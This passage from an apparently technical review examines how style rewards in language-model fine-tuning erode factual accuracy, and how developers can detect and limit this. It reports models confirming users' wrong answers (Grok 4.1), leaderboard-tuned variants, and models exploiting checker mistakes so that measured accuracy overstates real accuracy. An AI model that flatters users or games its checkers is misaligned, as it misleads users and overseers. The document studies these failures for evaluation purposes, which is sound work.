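GPT-5's main model also had a 26% lower rate of factual errors per claim than GPT-4o on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. Sycophancy and factual errors can evidently fall together, though GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in much more than this reward.

Evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, reports hallucination tests on three sets of prompts, including conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. But OpenAI describes these tests as a research signal and gives no error rate that would have stopped the release. The card has no section on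 sycophancy, though it covers the related concern of emotional reliance.

The same card describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol did significantly worse than the previous default model: 90.1% of its messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. These trials are better evidence than those in April 2025 because they measured undesirable responses as well as whether people liked the model, but rare failures are still easy to miss in a short trial.

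Later announcements also report accuracy figures alongside changes in tone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a March 2026 update that used user feedback to improve conversational flow and remove unnecessary caveats. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that hallucination rates fell by up to 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. As with brevity, such figures may not reflect the loss of a useful caveat.

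### A style reward that spread

OpenAI trained its models with a reward for following the style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality option, which called for playfulness and enthusiasm about knowledge. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how this reward unintentionally filled the models' answers with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly as metaphors.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it increased further with GPT-5.4. Investigators found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. They then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

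OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The company suggests that reusing the model's own outputs in supervised fine-tuning caused some of the spread, and it found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality.

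OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so its coding tool needed an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. OpenAI does not report a training run without the reward, but the comparisons during training are fairly strong evidence that the habit spread.

This case confirms, in a deployed system, the risk raised in the section on theory that a reward given on one kind of prompt can change answers to others. It does not show that the reward reduced accuracy, since a goblin metaphor is not a factual error. If a habit of avoiding corrections spread in the same way, it would be harder to spot, because searching for "goblin" is much easier than searching for corrections that a model failed to make.

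### Leaderboard votes

Developers also have a commercial reason to reward style, because public leaderboards rank models by popularity. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to score each model from visitors' votes.

In 2024 the site's operators tried to separate style from substance. Their method, set out in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds a term for style to the formula:

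P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style term))

The style term covers length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, the operators divide the difference between the two answers by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. They rescale the result and multiply it by a coefficient. They estimate the coefficients and the models' strengths together from the votes.

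The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for the formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of the rescaled length difference therefore gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers about a 56% chance of winning. When the operators left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

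| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so the adjustment, like the bias correction by Huang and colleagues, may remove credit that longer answers deserve. The adjustment also does not correct for voters who miss errors, so a style-controlled ranking does not measure accuracy. A short, plain, false answer that people like still gets full credit.

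Other evaluators have adopted similar corrections. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. OpenAI adjusts its scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because long answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. OpenAI estimated this rate by running several models at different verbosity settings.

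Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model's leaderboard version can differ from its public one. Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then said that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, which contained consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Meta replied that it tests many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models.

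The public version of Meta's Maverick model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Tuning a different version for voters had evidently improved its rank a great deal. It is unknown whether the tuning also made the answers less accurate, since voters' rankings don't measure errors.

### Grok 4.1

A November 2025 release by xAI comes closer to measuring the effect on accuracy. The company used reinforcement learning, with other AI models as judges, to improve its Grok model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the previous version 64.78% of the time, and that its two configurations ranked first and second on LMArena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

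xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also gives results for a sycophancy test in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Grok 4 accepted the wrong answer 7% of the time, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not. On the MASK test of honesty under pressure, the dishonesty rate rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Both rates rose even though xAI had trained the new model specifically to be honest and to avoid sycophancy.

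Accuracy on ordinary requests for information apparently improved. xAI had also trained the model to make fewer factual errors, and reports that it made significantly fewer than Grok 4 Fast when both could search the web. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would have concluded that accuracy had risen, and missed that the model now confirmed the mistakes of more users.

The two comparisons use different earlier models, and xAI did not publish a version trained without the style rewards, so other changes may explain the rise in sycophancy. It is also unclear how far xAI has since reversed this rise. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04% and a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, but the first figure comes from an internal test and the second from a revised version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

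## How to detect a loss of accuracy during fine-tuning

A developer can measure how much a style reward reduces accuracy by training the same model twice, once with the reward and once without it, and comparing the two versions' answers to factual questions. OpenAI and xAI published no such comparison for the releases described above. Small losses are easy to miss, however, and fact-checking tools make mistakes.

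### Two training runs with one difference

Both runs should start from the same model and use the same prompts, number of steps, KL coefficient and random seed (a number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices). Only the weight on style should differ. Accuracy can rise during training and still end up lower than it would have without the style reward, as in the four-answer example, so comparing the trained model only with its starting point can miss the loss.

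Removing the style reward can change training in ways unrelated to style. In GRPO, for example, the style term affects the spread of scores and therefore the effective weight on accuracy. A developer can test for this with a third run that shuffles the style scores among the answers to each prompt, which keeps their spread but stops them from favouring any style. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used a similar control, a run with random rewards, in its experiments on training models to reason in Greek. Developers who rewrite training examples instead can use the original examples and a rewrite in a different style as the equivalent controls.

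Both models then answer the same factual prompts with the same settings, and the prompts must stay the same from one evaluation to the next. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) replaced the 2024 original of one test with a version regenerated in 2026, and this change alone shifted the same model's score by about 19 points.

### Emotional context and false beliefs

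The developer should then ask the questions again with personal remarks and false beliefs added. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question in 18 ways, using nine contexts, each with and without a false belief. Every model received the same remark with the same question, so differences in wording could not explain differences between models. Their warm models' error rates were 6.8 points higher than the originals' on questions with neither emotion nor a false belief, and 12.1 points higher on questions with both.

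Asking each question with and without a user's false belief also separates sycophancy from ordinary error. Suppose the style-trained model gets 15% of plain questions wrong and the control gets 12% wrong. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the error rates rise to 30% for the style-trained model and 20% for the control. The gap grows from 3 points to 10, and the extra 7 points come from the style-trained model's stronger response to the user's belief.

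Testing many conditions produces false alarms. Eighteen versions of four question sets make 72 comparisons per model, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected for this statistically. A smaller team can instead choose one or two main comparisons before looking at the results.

### Separate counts

For long answers, the developer should report supported claims, unsupported claims, relevance and abstentions separately, because different problems produce different patterns.

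| Change when the style reward is added | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Supported and unsupported claims both rise | Longer answers, with some invented detail |
| Only unsupported claims rise | More invention at the same level of detail |
| Both fall and abstentions rise | More caution |
| Supported claims hold steady, but fewer are relevant | Padding with true statements |

A combined score can hide these patterns. Amatya and colleagues tested a model after a published training method had raised its accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score counted only the questions the model answered. Across all 500 questions, its abstentions had risen from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

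Average precision also depends on how empty answers are scored. Another model often gave one-word replies that contained no claims. Its average precision on one set of prompts was 10% when these replies were scored as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

Even separate counts weight every fact equally. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore compares an answer with a list of facts relevant to the question and gives more weight to the important ones. This would show when a biography had replaced its subject's main achievement with a minor one.

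### An early warning during training

The covariance rule allows a check that takes less work and can be done during training. In methods such as GRPO, the model already writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer can be scored for style and accuracy. The developer calculates the covariance of the two scores within each prompt and then averages the results across prompts, because pooling the answers first would mix in differences in difficulty between prompts.

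Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one prompt. Ten are true, with an average style score of 0.4, and six are false, with an average of 0.7. The covariance is 10/16 × 6/16 × (0.4 − 0.7), or about −0.07. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, raising the style weight by 0.02 would lower accuracy on that prompt by about 1.4 points under ideal training. Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate, so the average over hundreds of prompts is more useful. If it is negative or falling, the developer should run the full audit early. The same calculation on the starting model's answers can warn of a problem before training begins. (For length, the non-length reward gain described earlier is another useful figure to log.)

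*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends plotting each part of the reward separately and tracking its correlation with measures that the reward does not include. A low or unstable correlation is a warning sign, but a high one does not prove safety because it may fail in unusual conditions.

Ideally, the accuracy score in the log should come from a checker that training does not use. Otherwise the model may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, and the log will not show the loss of accuracy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that diagnostics become less reliable when developers add them to the training objective or use them to decide when to stop training.

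### Why small losses escape notice

Suppose a style reward raises a model's error rate from 10% to 12%. A product that gives a million factual answers a day would make 20,000 more errors a day, but many tests would miss the increase. Measured error rates depend partly on which prompts happen to be in the test, so a small difference can easily be due to chance.

Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts needed for each is

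n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for this significance level and power. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 prompts per model. Detecting a rise of 7.43 points, the average in the warmth study, takes about 330 prompts per model from the same starting point. With 500 prompts per model, a test would detect the two-point rise about 17% of the time.

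Giving both models the same prompts removes much of the noise, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the models answer the same 1,000 prompts, with error rates of 10% for the control and 12% for the style-trained model. Only the control is right on 40 prompts, and only the style-trained model is right on 20. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. An unpaired test would put that chance at about 15%, too high for the difference to count as significant.

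The number of prompts for a paired test depends on d, the share of prompts on which exactly one model is right, and on δ, the change in the error rate:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Rise in errors | Unpaired, per model | Paired, d = 15% | Paired, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 2,900 | 2,000 |
| 10% to 17.43% | 330 | 210 | 130 |

Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.3-point drop in accuracy using about 20,000 prompts. Their compressed models mostly gave the same answers as the originals. A fine-tuned model may differ more, so detecting the same drop may take more prompts. Some differences are also harmless. When they reran an unchanged model or ran it on different hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

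Pairing can also settle doubtful results for long answers. In separate evaluations, Amatya and colleagues found that a published model scored 2.72 points higher than the model it was built on. But when they scored a single model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.51 points, with a 95% interval from −2.05 to +5.04, so the gain could have been noise. They then scored both models together on 190 prompts and found a gain of 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15.

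Averaging several answers to each question reduces noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be at least about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Single runs on small tests are especially unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the seed used during testing changed.

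Repeating a question with different personal remarks adds less information than asking a new question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error of a score. A team that asks 250 questions in four versions should therefore group the versions of each question when calculating the standard error, rather than treat the 1,000 prompts as independent.

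Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong over repeated attempts. This nearly halved the size of one large test and kept most of the informative prompts. It fits the covariance rule, which predicts the largest effects on prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Dropping every prompt with consistent results would be risky in a style audit, though, because a model may answer a plain question correctly every time but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it.

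### Differences between training runs

Testing on more prompts does not remove the randomness in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. The difference between two of these models could easily have been significant in a paired test, even though only the seed had changed.

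They give a formula for how many training runs each version needs:

runs = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, which was 4.4 points in their runs, and z₁ and z₂ are again 1.96 and 0.84 for 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a 7.43-point loss would require about six runs of each version, and detecting a two-point loss would require about 76. These numbers are rough because three runs give a poor estimate of σ. The low-scoring model also often failed to give its answer in the requested format, so results in other projects may vary less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly advises against claiming a two-point accuracy gain from a single run of reinforcement learning.

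Testing several models gives some protection against a single unusual run. Ibrahim and colleagues averaged their main result over five models, so one run that happened to be 7.7 points too low would have shifted the average by only about 1.5 points.

### How far to trust factuality scores

Amatya and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the scoring method. They used VeriScore for long answers and a language model as judge for short ones. The table shows how much each change in method affected the scores of models that wrote long answers, except for the last row, which is about short answers.

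| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on broader factual prompts |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking of models changes |
| Use a different target K | F1 shifts by more than 0.1 |
| Score the same answers again | Fewer than half yield an identical list of claims |
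| Use a different judge | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. If those rates held for all biography claims, the untrained model's measured precision of 35% would correspond to about 57%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample was not representative and the two researchers disagreed on 22% of the claims. The relevance filter was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the first row of the table probably overstates how much irrelevant material the answers contained.

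If a checker makes the same mistakes for both models, a comparison between them can still be sound. But a style reward might change how often the checker makes mistakes. For example, a reward for detail could lead a model to add obscure facts that are true but hard to find by searching, and the checker would count them as errors. The developer should therefore check some rejected and some accepted claims from both models by hand.

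Planting known errors is another way to test a checker. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) made correct answers worse in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step changed 4 July to 5 August, and the second also changed 1776 to 1781. Scorers that broke answers into claims tracked the decline better than a language model's overall judgement did. For a style audit, a developer could plant the same errors in plain and styled versions of each answer, as in the counterfactual tests of reward models. If the checker catches fewer errors in the styled versions, the audit will underestimate the loss of accuracy.

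A second judge is also worth using on a sample of answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that judgments varied more between different language models than between runs of the same model.

### Similarity scores are poor fidelity checks

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. Comparing the lists is inexpensive and needs no fact-checker. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used 8,327 texts to test whether this comparison can show if a rewrite preserves the facts. For each text, a language model wrote a near-copy with one altered fact and a differently worded version that kept the facts. One original described charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changed "magnesium" to "beryllium", while the faithful version kept the metal and reworded the sentence.

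An embedding model with 80 million parameters scored the near-copy with an altered fact as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered texts and 0.827 for the faithful ones, so a cutoff of 0.9 would accept a typical altered text and reject a typical faithful one. A team that filtered warm rewrites this way could keep those with a changed fact and discard the ones it wants, whose tone has changed most.

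The test was unusually hard because the faithful versions were on average about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their similarity. Even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, though, the altered texts scored higher on average. Adeola tested only one base model and did not have people check the generated texts. The 99.58% figure is strong evidence that high similarity does not guarantee matching facts, but because of these limits it is not a general error rate.

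Adeola trained the model to prefer faithful versions, but this helped only partly. The trained model ranked them first in 29.37% of cases, and it gave low scores to some accurate summaries because they left out details. A similarity score may still help find answers that have drifted off topic, but checking facts requires comparing individual claims.

### What each check misses, and a minimum audit

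Each check has gaps that another can partly fill.

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Runs with and without the style reward | Losses smaller than the usual variation between runs |
| Plain factual questions | Agreement with users' mistakes |
| Questions with emotions and false beliefs | Failures in longer conversations or situations that nobody thought to test |
| Claim counts | Missing caveats, and true claims for which the checker finds no evidence |
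| Covariance log | Habits that spread to other kinds of prompt, and errors that the accuracy score misses |
| Checks by people | Persuasive errors, if they lack time or evidence |

A small team could start with:

- two training runs that differ only in the style reward, repeated with new seeds if it can afford to
- 1,000 factual questions, each asked once plainly and once with an emotional remark and a false belief
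- separate counts of correct, incorrect and declined answers, plus supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims for a smaller set of long answers
- a check by hand of 100 claims from each model, half of them rejected by the automatic checker
- a log of the covariance within each prompt, if training uses reinforcement learning.

If the models disagree on 10% of the plain questions, a paired test on 1,000 of those questions has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate of about 2.8 percentage points. The *evalci* (2026) library for Python can run these comparisons and calculate how many questions a test needs. The team should publish the range of losses consistent with its results, because a non-significant difference does not mean that accuracy stayed the same. For example, if the team measures a one-point loss with a two-point margin of error, it has not ruled out a three-point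 loss.

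## How to combine style and accuracy rewards

A developer whose style reward lowers accuracy may not have to drop it, because the loss of accuracy depends partly on how training combines the style and accuracy rewards. The simplest method is to add the two. The developer can also reward style only when the answer is true, rescale each reward before adding them, or set a minimum level of accuracy. If the preference for style comes from a reward model, the developer can try to remove it from that model.

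### Weighted sums

The weighted sum is the reward from the section on theory, wT·T + wS·S, where T is an answer's score for truth and S its score for style. If T is either 0 or 1 and S lies between 0 and 1, setting wT above wS guarantees that every true answer outscores every false one. Style can still reduce accuracy, because a styled false answer earns more than a plain false one. In the four-answer example from the same section, doubling the weight on truth to 2b while keeping style at b raises accuracy to 86.2%, but the truth reward alone would raise it to 91.7%.

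Lowering the weight on a style reward may also have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to a model learning to write shorter answers much sooner than it can learn harder mathematics. A smaller model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

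GRPO's rescaling probably adds to the problem, since it cancels the weight on style whenever the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong.

### Paying for style only when the answer is true

A gated reward pays for style only if the answer passes an accuracy check:

reward = wT·T + wS·S if the answer passes, and wT·T if it fails

The table applies this to the four-answer example, with both weights equal to b.

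| Answer | Start | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 50% | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| True, styled | 10% | 24.5% | 29.6% |
| False, plain | 10% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| False, styled | 30% | 27.1% | 12.0% |
| Total true | 60% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| Total styled | 40% | 51.6% | 41.6% |

The gated reward leads to higher accuracy than the 80.3% achieved with the truth reward alone, because the style bonus increases the reward for some of the true answers. Under ideal training, adding a gated style reward cannot lower accuracy if the checker makes no mistakes and the style score is never negative. However, fewer answers are styled than when the two rewards are simply added together.

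Real checkers do make mistakes. Suppose that one checker supplies the truth reward and also controls the gate. It accepts every true answer but also passes some of the false ones, whether plain or styled. Final accuracy then depends on how many false answers it passes:

| False answers passed | Weighted sum | Truth reward only | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 66.2% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
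| 20% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 68.7% | 59.2% |

The gate always beats the sum, but once the checker passes about 10% of false answers, the style reward starts to reduce accuracy instead of improving it. In the last row, the gated model is slightly less accurate than it was before training.

The checker's own figures would not show this loss. In the 20% row, the share of false answers that pass the checker rises from a fifth to about three-fifths, because training rewards those answers as if they were true. The checker would measure accuracy at 89% when the real figure is 72%. The loss would be even larger if styled false answers were more likely to pass than plain ones, which is plausible because polished writing often misleads human raters and reward models.

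### Length rewards for correct answers only

A gate that applies the style term only to correct answers can reduce accuracy, even with a perfect checker, if that term is a penalty instead of a bonus. Peng and colleagues tested a length penalty gated this way, and accuracy on school mathematics problems was nine points lower with the penalty than without it. They identify two faults in this way of mixing rewards.

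The first, which they call dilution of the length baseline, arises because GRPO compares each answer with the average of its whole group, including wrong answers that score zero. Let p be the share of correct answers in the group, L̄ their average length and γ the penalty per token. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer of length L has the advantage

(1 − p) − γ(L − p·L̄)

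The formula compares an answer's length with p·L̄, but it would be fairer to compare it with L̄, the average length of the correct answers. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 900 and 1,100 tokens, and that γ is 0.0005. Then p·L̄ is only 250 tokens, and the 900-token answer gets an advantage of 0.425 even though it is shorter than the average correct answer. Comparing it with L̄ would give it an advantage of 0.80.

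Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores much of the lost gap between correct and wrong answers, so this derivation may overstate the problem there. But when every answer in a group is correct, as may happen on easy questions, the division magnifies even a tiny penalty. This could help explain why accuracy fell most on the easiest test.

The second fault, mentioned earlier, is that a penalty mild enough for hard problems may do too little to shorten answers to easy ones.

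To fix both faults, Peng and colleagues compare lengths only among correct answers and multiply the length term by p. The pressure to be brief then almost disappears on problems the model rarely solves. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of the AIME25 competition problems, compared with 25.0% after training for correctness alone, and used 14% fewer tokens. Without the multiplication by p, it solved only 21.9%. Without the restriction to correct answers, it solved 25.4% but saved far fewer tokens.

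These differences are small. AIME25 has 30 problems, so 4.6 points is fewer than two problems. On a second model, the full method scored 29.8% on this test, slightly below the 30.8% from training for correctness alone.

A bonus avoids the problem with penalties. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, give each correct answer

length bonus = δ + α(1 − δ) × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest)

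and give wrong answers no bonus. "Longest" and "shortest" refer to the correct answers to the same question, α controls how much brevity matters, and δ is the minimum bonus. Being long can therefore never make a correct answer worth less than it would be without the bonus. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to Olympiad problems became 46.3% shorter, while accuracy rose by 4.6%. However, the method also cuts some solutions short during training and prompts the model to answer at once, so the reward may not deserve all the credit.

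A length penalty can also be limited to wrong answers. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) found in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* that reinforcement learning made models that interpret images answer too briefly, which often made the answers less accurate. They penalised a wrong answer only if it was shorter than the shortest correct one in its group. This kept answers from shrinking without rewarding correct answers for being long.

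### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards together before normalising them, which can discard information. Suppose a model writes two answers to each question, and each answer can earn one point for accuracy and one for brevity. On one question, the two answers earn zero points and one point, and on another they earn zero and two. GRPO gives both pairs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so it reinforces an answer that is both correct and brief no more than an answer that is only one of them.

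Liu and colleagues avoid this by normalising each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = wT × (T − average T) / (standard deviation of T) + wS × (S − average S) / (standard deviation of S)

The second group's advantages become −1.41 and 1.41, while the first group's stay the same. The method, called GDPO, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions to keep them stable.

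A comparison of GDPO with GRPO covered three models and five sets of mathematics problems, again with a limit of 4,000 tokens. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 combinations and equal in one, and it nearly always kept more answers within the limit. On the 2024 AIME problems, though, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before. For example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. The comparison did not include models trained on correctness alone, so it does not measure the full loss of accuracy caused by the length reward.

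Style can still make up for an error when the rewards are normalised separately. Suppose that two of three answers are correct but too long, and the third is short but wrong. With equal weights, the normalised rewards cancel in GDPO's formula, so all three answers get an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO preserves a useful difference.

GDPO can favour a wrong answer over correct ones. Suppose that eight of 16 answers are correct, and that the only answer within the length limit is wrong. If the two rewards are simply added, that answer and each correct answer score one point. If they are normalised separately, as in GDPO, the wrong answer has an advantage of about 2.8, compared with 0.7 for each correct answer, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare features more weight.

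A gate solves both problems, since a wrong answer then earns nothing for being short. Liu and colleagues tested the combination on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO combined with a gate improved on the untrained model. On the other four tests, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points. The gate also made the effect of the weight on length predictable, so that lower weights allowed steadily more long answers.

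Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler alternative, but it did badly in another of their experiments, which trained a small model to use software tools. Average accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO (29.3% against 30.2%), but none of the outputs had the required format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

### Setting a floor for accuracy

A constraint states the developer's priority directly. Training maximises style, minus the KL penalty, on condition that average accuracy stays at or above a floor, c. The standard way to solve such a problem is to build the condition into the objective, which is then called a Lagrangian:

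average S + λ × (average T − c) − b × KL divergence

The multiplier λ is never negative. After each round of training, the developer updates it:

new λ = λ + η × (c − measured accuracy), or zero if that is negative

Here η is the step size. The multiplier rises when accuracy is below the floor and falls when accuracy is above it.

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum with weight λ on truth and 1 on style, so the constraint sets the weight automatically. In the four-answer example with b equal to 1 and a floor of 80%, accuracy is 69.6% when λ is 1, so λ rises. When λ is 2, accuracy is 86.2%, so λ falls. It settles at about 1.56, where accuracy is 80%.

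*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies the idea to choices between two candidate answers, maximising a safety score while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.647. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 on the training data and reached −0.629 on the test data, while safety also improved. Both scores came from learned reward models, so the result shows that the multiplier can meet a target, but not that the answers were more helpful.

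The guarantee is weaker for a real language model than for an ideal one. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) trains models to write database queries by alternating GRPO with updates to the multipliers. It proves that the gap between the Lagrangian solution and the true constrained solution depends mainly on how closely the model can represent the ideal distribution of answers.

A floor on average accuracy can also hide a failure on one kind of prompt. A model that gets 99% of easy questions right and 61% of medical ones meets an 80% floor if the two kinds are equally common. Developers could instead set a floor for each kind. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general method, in which each constraint has its own multiplier and the remaining rewards keep fixed weights. Any floor applies only to measured accuracy, so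 the gated model that scored 89% according to its checker would pass an 85% floor, although its real accuracy was 72%.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, minimised the length of answers subject to an accuracy floor for each problem, which the model had to solve at least 80% of the time. They found a gradually changing multiplier too slow and too sensitive to its settings, so they used a simple rule instead. If the model met the floor in the previous round, they cut its token budget for that problem by the difference between the longest and the median correct answer. Otherwise, they restored the maximum budget.

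After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote answers that were 65% shorter and 15% more accurate than before, on average, across five mathematics tests. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from the ordinary reward for correctness, which was also part of the training.

*LACONIC* (2026) constrains length instead of accuracy. It maximises the task reward while keeping the average length within a budget. The budget takes priority, so accuracy falls if the budget is too tight for the task.

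Another option is to limit how far training raises each reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for this that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer first finds the point at which raising a reward further stops improving a trusted measure of quality. Training then raises each reward only to that point, with a separate multiplier for each. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1, but this made them slow to respond, so the 2025 paper cuts them off at those limits instead. A ceiling suits style, where a moderate amount may be enough, but finding it requires extra training runs and a trusted measure of quality.

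### Taking length out of the reward model

These designs assume the developer has separate scores for truth and style, but a reward model gives only one score, which may already include a preference for length. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each token. Researchers have also tried to change the reward model itself.

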